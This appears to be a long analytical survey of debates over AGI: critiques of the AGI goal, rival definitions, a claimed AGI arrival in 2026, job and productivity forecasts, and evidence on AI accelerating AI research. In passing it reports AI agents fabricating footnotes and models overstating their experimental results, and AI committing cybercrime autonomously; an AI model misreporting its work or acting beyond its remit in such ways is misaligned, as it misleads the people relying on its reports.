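Ballatore and Natale reject the usual story of AI summers and winters. They point out that popular science magazines printed enthusiasts and sceptics together even in the confident 1960s. In their view, the controversy kept the myth alive because people keep proposing new answers to a question that has no definite one. In 2022, for instance, the engineer Blake Lemoine said that Google's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google dismissed the claim, but the argument brought the old question to a new audience. If Ballatore and Natale are right, Dreyfus and Marcus helped to sustain the idea they were attacking.

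This explains well why people kept trying, but a long controversy can also end in a discovery. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced he had detected gravitational waves. Other laboratories could not reproduce his result, and physicists argued about it for years. Far more sensitive instruments finally detected such waves in 2015. Ballatore and Natale were neutral on whether human-level AI is possible, although they expected hopes for it to be disappointed again.

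### TESCREAL and eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to a family of movements. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who helped to write the "stochastic parrots" paper, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. Their acronym covers seven movements:

- Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.
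- Extropians and cosmists want humanity to settle space and create new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky, try to improve their reasoning and decisions.
- Effective altruists use evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

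Gebru and Torres connect these movements with eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres argue that his successors kept the aim of creating superior beings but replaced breeding with technology, and that the old prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Globaia adds in its summary of the paper that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

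Where a belief came from does not show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which scientists of all political views now use. History could still explain whom the builders of AGI want to benefit, but that requires evidence about what they do today. Biased systems are not enough evidence, because programs that nobody built in pursuit of AGI can also be biased. In 2015 Google's photo software, a narrow program for sorting pictures, labelled Black people as gorillas.

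There is better evidence that these movements influenced who founded the companies. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI and persuaded rich people to fund it. Farrell, a political scientist and critic of these ideas, allows that the first breakthroughs might not have happened without them. But the Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI, so people can adopt the goal without belonging to this Californian circle.

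In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the opposing sides in Silicon Valley's quarrels share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan objects to assuming that everyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within thirty years would make preventing that a priority, whatever their philosophy.

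Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a bridge for a stated load, but nobody can test a system for every use if its makers say it will do everything. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. Testing a general model on many particular uses reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

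Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that "AGI" is a vague name for something that is supposed to bring endless abundance, and that the term helps executives collect private and public money without accounting for it. They call it a cover for abandoning the social contract. Andreessen, for instance, has said that AI will "crash wages" but make goods almost free. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone might own a share of AI computing power.

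The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a limitless benefit can outweigh any drawback. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it. The promise of AGI comes with no explanation of how it would cut emissions, which someone selling a new heat pump would have to give. AI Now adds that people who talk this way treat technologists as experts on everything. Nurses and other workers then have little say in how their workplaces use AI.

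The promise of AGI has helped to attract money. In January 2025 the SoftBank chairman Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" as he joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. The promise has had a less consistent influence on policy. Hanna and Bender say it also encourages limits on regulation, and they cite the House's vote in 2025 for a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

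Farrell concluded from private conversations that prominent officials in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon. He thinks this expectation was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. If he is right, belief in AGI changed national policy, though not simply in the industry's favour, since the controls cost American chip makers sales.

To show that AGI is an excuse, critics would need to find cases where a government or company would have acted differently without it. Internal documents could provide this evidence. Schmidt's remark shows only that someone has used AGI to dismiss a real harm, not that the argument changed anyone's decision.

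Many people who warn of powerful AI have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. Farrell thinks the great majority of believers are no more hypocritical than other people. They may have other interests, such as research grants. But AI Now argues that describing AI as all-powerful makes it look worth buying and feeds talk of an arms race with China, even when the speaker is sincere.

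These critics have shown a lot about funding and some about policy, but much less about capability. For example, AI Now cites scholars who say that large models can only reflect or remix what people have created, but the proofs of 2026 contradict this view. Even if a company exaggerates to raise money, it can use that money to build something that works.

### Inevitability and democratic choice

O'Sullivan is less concerned with whether superintelligence will come than with who decides. He argues that its promoters make it seem inevitable, and he writes that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. The promoters forecast AGI in five to twenty years, a convenient range like the one Armstrong and Sotala found in older forecasts. In his account, journalists repeat the forecast, governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, and young researchers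 go where the funding is. Other kinds of AI then lack funds, so the future comes to resemble the prediction.

He wants citizens and workers to make more of these decisions. People can debate whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how to train a neural network, just as they debate transport without understanding engines. He gives current examples, such as unions that negotiate limits on management by algorithm and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that control how others use their communities' data.

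Superintelligence reached the political agenda quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, noted that it had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of the threat, and his government was planning an AI summit centred on safety rather than jobs, privacy or human rights.

It is less clear that this attention reduced concern about present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that talk of human extinction seems neutral but diverts attention from immediate effects that are harder to measure. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such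 as bias. The experiments measured public opinion, but governments, which have limited staff and time, may respond differently. Comparing what regulators spent on each kind of risk before and after 2023 would be a more direct test.

People who take AI very seriously can accept much of O'Sullivan's case. *On Inevitability* (2026) describes how AI went in five years from barely stringing a sentence together to committing cybercrime on its own, but still denies that superintelligence must follow. Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* takes the risk of extinction seriously and questions the excuse that someone else will build AGI anyway. Tech Policy Press's *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence* argues that pursuing AGI raises a democratic problem whether AGI is hype or achievable. If anything, the problem is more urgent if AGI is near, because there is less time to decide.

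O'Sullivan's claim that AGI forecasts are always postponed has held up less well. By 2026 some of the people he criticises, who had earlier said that AGI was years away, were saying that it had arrived.

### A goal without an agreed meaning

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a case about science. Besides creating an illusion of agreement, they argue, the goal encourages five other mistakes:

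- Researchers run poor experiments, because a vague goal leaves it unclear what they should measure.
- They present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- They adopt goals because of money or luck instead of merit, as when companies once crowded into expert systems and neglected neural networks.
- They call a system general and so put off deciding what it is for.
- They leave out other disciplines and the people whom AI will affect.

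The paper recommends many specific goals instead. It considers whether better definitions would solve the problem and concedes that they might help, but says people usually want AGI as a single goal to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many.

Each side has some support in the history of AI. DeepMind built AlphaFold for a specific purpose, predicting the shapes of proteins, and it won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Yet DeepMind was founded to pursue AGI, and OpenAI's pursuit of the same vague goal led to language models that replaced many specialised programs. To show that AGI is a worse goal, critics would need evidence that projects aimed at it produce less reliable or less useful results than comparable projects with specific aims.

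People disagree about what AGI means. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for AI that could replace people in industry and war, and the researcher Ben Goertzel and his circle spread it in the 2000s. The table compares Gubrud's definition with several collected in the paper, including one by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and another by the Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig.

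| Definition | What counts as AGI | Did AI meet it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | AI usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | No |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, reported in 2024 | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Not shown |
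| Suleyman, 2023 | AI that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people | No |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | A matter of degree, measured on several scales such as topics, tasks and languages | Yes, already in 2023, according to them |
| Chollet, 2024 | AI so capable that nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI | Unsettled |

The profit test measures commercial success more than ability, since a very capable system could earn little in a price war and a narrow one that chose advertisements well could earn a fortune. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of performance instead of a single threshold, and placed ChatGPT at the lowest, "emerging AGI".

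### The claim that AGI arrived in September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI had reason to be careful with the term when the contract gave it legal consequences, but that reason no longer applied by September.

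Within days Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement of the year. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, which is a good reason to look for other evidence.

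ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, although the model's most striking score came from ARC Prize's test. Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim. Monroe (2026) wrote in *The AGI Inquisition* that online attacks on Gebru, Bender and other critics had increased. Monroe added that companies had surely organised some of these attacks, but offered no evidence that they had.

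Both sides could cite real results, and they could accept every score and still disagree about AGI because it had more than one definition. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What Would Count as AGI Really Arriving?"; 吴, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 59.3% on complex professional tasks and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office work. Someone who thinks of AGI as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems could cite ARC-AGI-3, while someone who prefers the definition in OpenAI's charter could cite AutomationBench and conclude that the company's president had spoken too soon.

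Progress in AI can be real even if the term "AGI" is vague, just as people can count a growing town's inhabitants without being able to name the day it becomes a city. 吴 also reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people may not find a turning point even afterwards. If he is right, people may never agree on when AGI arrived, but they will still be able to record when AI first did each particular job as well as a person.

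## Claims that AI will soon transform work and institutions, 2013 to 2026

A machine can do part of a job as well as a person without putting anyone out of work. Two well-known predictions made before language models arrived were wrong largely because they drew hasty conclusions about jobs from what machines could do. Later forecasts have faced the same problem, and the most ambitious of them is meant to avoid it by starting inside the companies that build AI.

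### Two predictions about jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They arrived at the figure in four steps:

1. At a workshop, machine-learning researchers read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as fully automatable or not.
2. Frey and Osborne took scores for every occupation from a government database. They used nine scores for things that machines found difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
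3. A program learned from the 70 marked occupations which scores went with which answer. It then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted a probability above 70% as high risk. Occupations above that line employed 47% of workers.

The method essentially extended the workshop's opinions about 70 occupations to the other 632. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do the high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, laws and the price of the machines, but many newspapers reported the figure as if they had. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at individual workers' tasks instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. Most workers had some that were hard to automate, and the American figure fell to 9%.

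In 2023, ten years after the forecast, the United States had about 20 million more jobs, and unemployment was below 4%. The forecast's second decade runs until 2033, so it could still come true, but its ranking of occupations already looks odd. It gave waiters and accountants a 94% chance of being automatable, and writers and software developers about 4%. Language models became good at writing and programming long before any robot could wait on tables in an ordinary restaurant.

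Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction in 2016, when he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Radiology seemed ideal for automation because the images are digital and a network can learn from millions of them.

By 2025 regulators had approved hundreds of AI programs for radiology, yet American hospitals were offering a record number of training places and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Deena Mousa, who examined the prediction that year, gives several reasons. Most of the programs look for one type of problem, and many work less well at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Insurers and regulators usually want a doctor to sign the report.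 Reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, and when scans get faster and cheaper, doctors order more of them.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, begins inside an AI company, unlike the predictions of Frey, Osborne and Hinton, which concerned other people's workplaces. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own models to build better ones, and the rest of the world plays little part until that process is nearly over.

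Programming comes first in the scenario because computers can check much of it automatically, which lets developers train models on it intensively. But AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the forecasters call research taste, and the experiments use scarce chips. As a result, even perfect programmers speed up progress only about fivefold. The larger gains come after AI also acquires research taste.

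| Stage | Date in the scenario | Pace of AI progress, compared with people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
| AI also matches the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI is far better than any human AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| AI is far better than people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

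An advance that would take people ten years takes about five months at 25 times the normal pace and two weeks at 250 times. The scenario therefore allows later steps to be much harder than earlier ones, provided the difficulty does not grow faster than the speed. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion required the same condition.

Wiblin points out a weakness in the first step of this argument. As AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of the staff's work at an AI company, and the messy work that remains could take many years longer to automate.

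The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because time horizons had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

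That cut exposed a problem with the method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace software engineers, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extend that trend.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

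They tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave a date in the summer or early autumn of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. METR's estimate also surprised them. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and they can't firmly explain why it was wrong. The model underestimated this speed-up, but it could also overestimate later progress.

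### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity, a "normal" technology that changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They argued that forecasters treat AI progress as one process when it has several parts that move at different speeds.

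- Invention produces new methods and more capable models, and it can be very fast.
- Application turns a model into a product that works reliably for a particular purpose. It is slower, because developers discover many problems only when people use the product.
- Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to make use of the product. This is slowest of all, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

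For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's tests, but outside researchers who studied its use at a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which made its test results look better but gave the doctor no useful warning. Even with better prediction methods, people still have to find such faults one at a time, and a hospital that has been misled once will be slower to buy the next tool.

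Office work has a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a member of the organisation's staff gave three of his own tasks to AI agents in February. By then leading models matched professionals on GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks assembled by OpenAI with hundreds of experts. But Claude built a good-looking website for an economic model whose predictions were badly wrong, and it wrote an article that he would rather have rewritten from scratch than edited. ChatGPT's agent copied another article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes. Models have improved a great deal since, so these failures are weak evidence of what models could do by the end of the year. His more lasting observation is that when AI takes over a task, people spend more time on whatever it still cannot do, which they often cannot identify in advance.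 Forecasts that reduce a job to its most obvious task, as Hinton's did, will therefore tend to be too early.

Maximalists reply that a sufficiently capable AI could help firms adopt it, or run a new firm that competes with the old ones. They also reply that AI companies are the first to use their own models, which sceptics find harder to answer. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use a new model in its research, its staff know how to use it, and a bad experiment harms no patient. The delays in application and adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore shortest in AI research, where the forecast in *AI 2027* depends on short delays. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research does not guarantee faster progress. Scientists publish far more papers than they did fifty years ago, but the rate of discovery has not risen nearly as much, which is a good reason to measure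 progress itself rather than the amount of work done.

Their view is one form of a broader expectation, that AI will take over many human tasks without ending the economy or the system of states as people know them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this the "replacement doctrine" in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Some who hold it agree with maximalists about jobs but disagree about almost everything else. They expect AI to do nearly all work, with people living as owners and consumers.

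### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who later that year shared a Nobel Prize, put numbers on the sceptical case in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the share of those tasks in the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. His inputs came from other researchers' studies:

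1. AI could affect tasks that account for about 20% of American wages.
2. It would be profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks.
3. In two experiments, AI reduced the labour needed for a task by an average of 27%. Since wages are a little over half of costs, this cuts total cost by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments behind it had used tasks that were easy to learn.

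His critics mostly accept the multiplication and dispute the inputs. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often has to pay for a separate system for each task. A language model can do many tasks, and millions of customers share its cost. The 27% came from experiments on customer support and professional writing with models that are now several generations old. The table changes one input at a time, and then all of them together:

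| Change to the inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Tasks worth 50% of wages affected, instead of 20% | 1.7% |
| 80% of those profitable to automate, instead of 23% | 2.3% |
| Cost savings twice as large | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 11.5% |

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to a range of published inputs and estimated productivity gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. Their middle estimate, 0.68 points, is about ten times Acemoglu's.

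Even the last row of the table comes to only about 1.1% a year. That would be a large gain for one technology, but it is far less than a hundred years of progress in ten. The formula cannot produce a result that large from plausible inputs, because it counts only savings on things the economy already does. It leaves out new products and faster science, which Acemoglu thought would matter little within ten years. Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for fairly small changes. His calculation is a useful estimate for AI that helps office workers, but it cannot show that AI will remain that kind of technology, and maximalists believe it won't.

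### How much AI speeds up AI research

The main AI companies all published evidence on this in 2026, but the evidence conflicted. Anthropic reported the most dramatic figures. In an October securities filing, it said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second-quarter figure had been eight times, and Anthropic warned then that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

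A better measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

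OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Because staff chose which tasks to assign, the figures do not show what share of all research the agents could do.

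Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But at the end of November, the laboratory's leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. The companies may differ in how they use AI, or only in how they measure and describe it.

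METR had a better view of Anthropic's progress than any other outsider. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure that led Kokotajlo's group to revise its dates.

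The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Readers also cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that anyone who looked only at released models could argue there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

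Anthropic was more reserved in public than in private. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double. A private version of its report gave a central estimate just under double and said the true figure might be higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

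Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and AI has not sped up that growth, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

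That agreement offers limited reassurance, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker then, but the error in judgment could persist. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

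Experiments avoid this problem. In the pilot study described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-fold gain between two models on one well-defined task supports the idea that newer models help researchers more, but it doesn't confirm anything like a tenfold gain.

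Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much AI contributed to the acceleration. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In the formula he uses, ten times the labour multiplies progress by about 3.5, and ten times the chips multiplies it by about 2.8. Counting the chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of what it did. The distinction between labour and chips matters for the forecasts because a company can copy a model far more easily than it can keep multiplying its supply of chips.

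Other tests measured whether models could come up with original ideas. In October Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In July Peter Kirgis and colleagues had let agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

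These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. The early part of the *AI 2027* chain then looks roughly right, and in late 2026 it was ahead of schedule. There is much less evidence for the step from excellent programmer to excellent researcher. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic withheld its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

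### Adoption, productivity and white-collar jobs

Change has been slower outside the AI companies. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than the year before.

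Customers are paying for AI. Wiblin reported in July that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annual rate of 700% over the previous six months, and he considers the argument that AI is useless no longer tenable. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, and by the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months, at about $50 billion.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the economy should be producing more per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that growth in output per hour was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, partly because companies were spending so much on building data centres, which adds to growth whether or not the data centres are used well.

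It is too early to tell from these numbers which economists are right. Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far too small to see in figures that move by more than that each quarter. The gain that Aghion and Bunel estimate would take several years to show up clearly. But the data count against the claim that a general transformation of work has already happened.

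Employment has changed more noticeably. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

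The report suggests AI as a possible cause. It is unlikely to be the only one, because the decline began about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. A firm that expects AI to do its junior work can stop recruiting, which costs less than dismissing people and attracts less attention.

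### Speed, scale and direction

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts what AI can do and does not confidently predict that progress is about to stop, but doubts the most dramatic forecasts. One general reason he gives is that the largest and fastest transformation in history is, on the face of it, unlikely to begin in the next few years, so the evidence for it has to be very strong.

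Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that maximalists are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading. AI may improve itself more slowly than they expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and society may change gradually. But he knows of no argument that rules out the faster change that maximalists expect, and thinks governments should take that possibility seriously even if they doubt it.

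This fits most of the critics here. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change nearly everything eventually, but think it might take decades because of delays in application and adoption. Tadepalli and Epoch AI give reasons to expect a slower feedback loop, but not to rule one out. Acemoglu fits less well. A gain of 0.66% in ten years and a century of progress in ten are both gains, but they differ so much in size that they are hardly versions of one prediction. Agreement about direction is therefore most informative when it is about something specific, such as AI doing a growing share of AI research.

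A prediction that is wrong only about speed can still do harm. Hinton defended his prediction about radiologists by saying he had the direction right, and he may yet turn out to be correct. But training a radiologist takes many years, and a country that had followed his advice in 2016 would now have too few. A government could also make the opposite mistake, by assuming it had decades to prepare when it had two years.

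## Surveys, bets and forecasting contests, 2012 to 2026

A government that doesn't know whether it has two years or twenty to prepare for AI that matches human abilities can ask experts, or look for people whose earlier forecasts came true. Since 2012, researchers have collected thousands of expert opinions on when such AI will arrive, and believers and sceptics have bet money on predictions with set dates. Most forecasters who put numbers on specific abilities in the early 2020s underestimated progress, but AGI did not arrive in 2025 as some people had predicted.

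### Expert surveys from 2012 to 2023

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 answered. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The median estimates were a 10% chance that it would exist by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

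These dates depended partly on who replied. People at two conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the answers, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Twenty-nine of the most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median was 2050. The groups disagreed more about whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The AGI group put the chance at 90%, and the most-cited researchers put it at 50%.

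Müller and Bostrom also reprint a poll from a 2006 conference that marked fifty years since Dartmouth. Of 123 people there, 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. AI changed too little over the next six years to explain why the later survey's results differed. The choice of people and questions probably mattered more.

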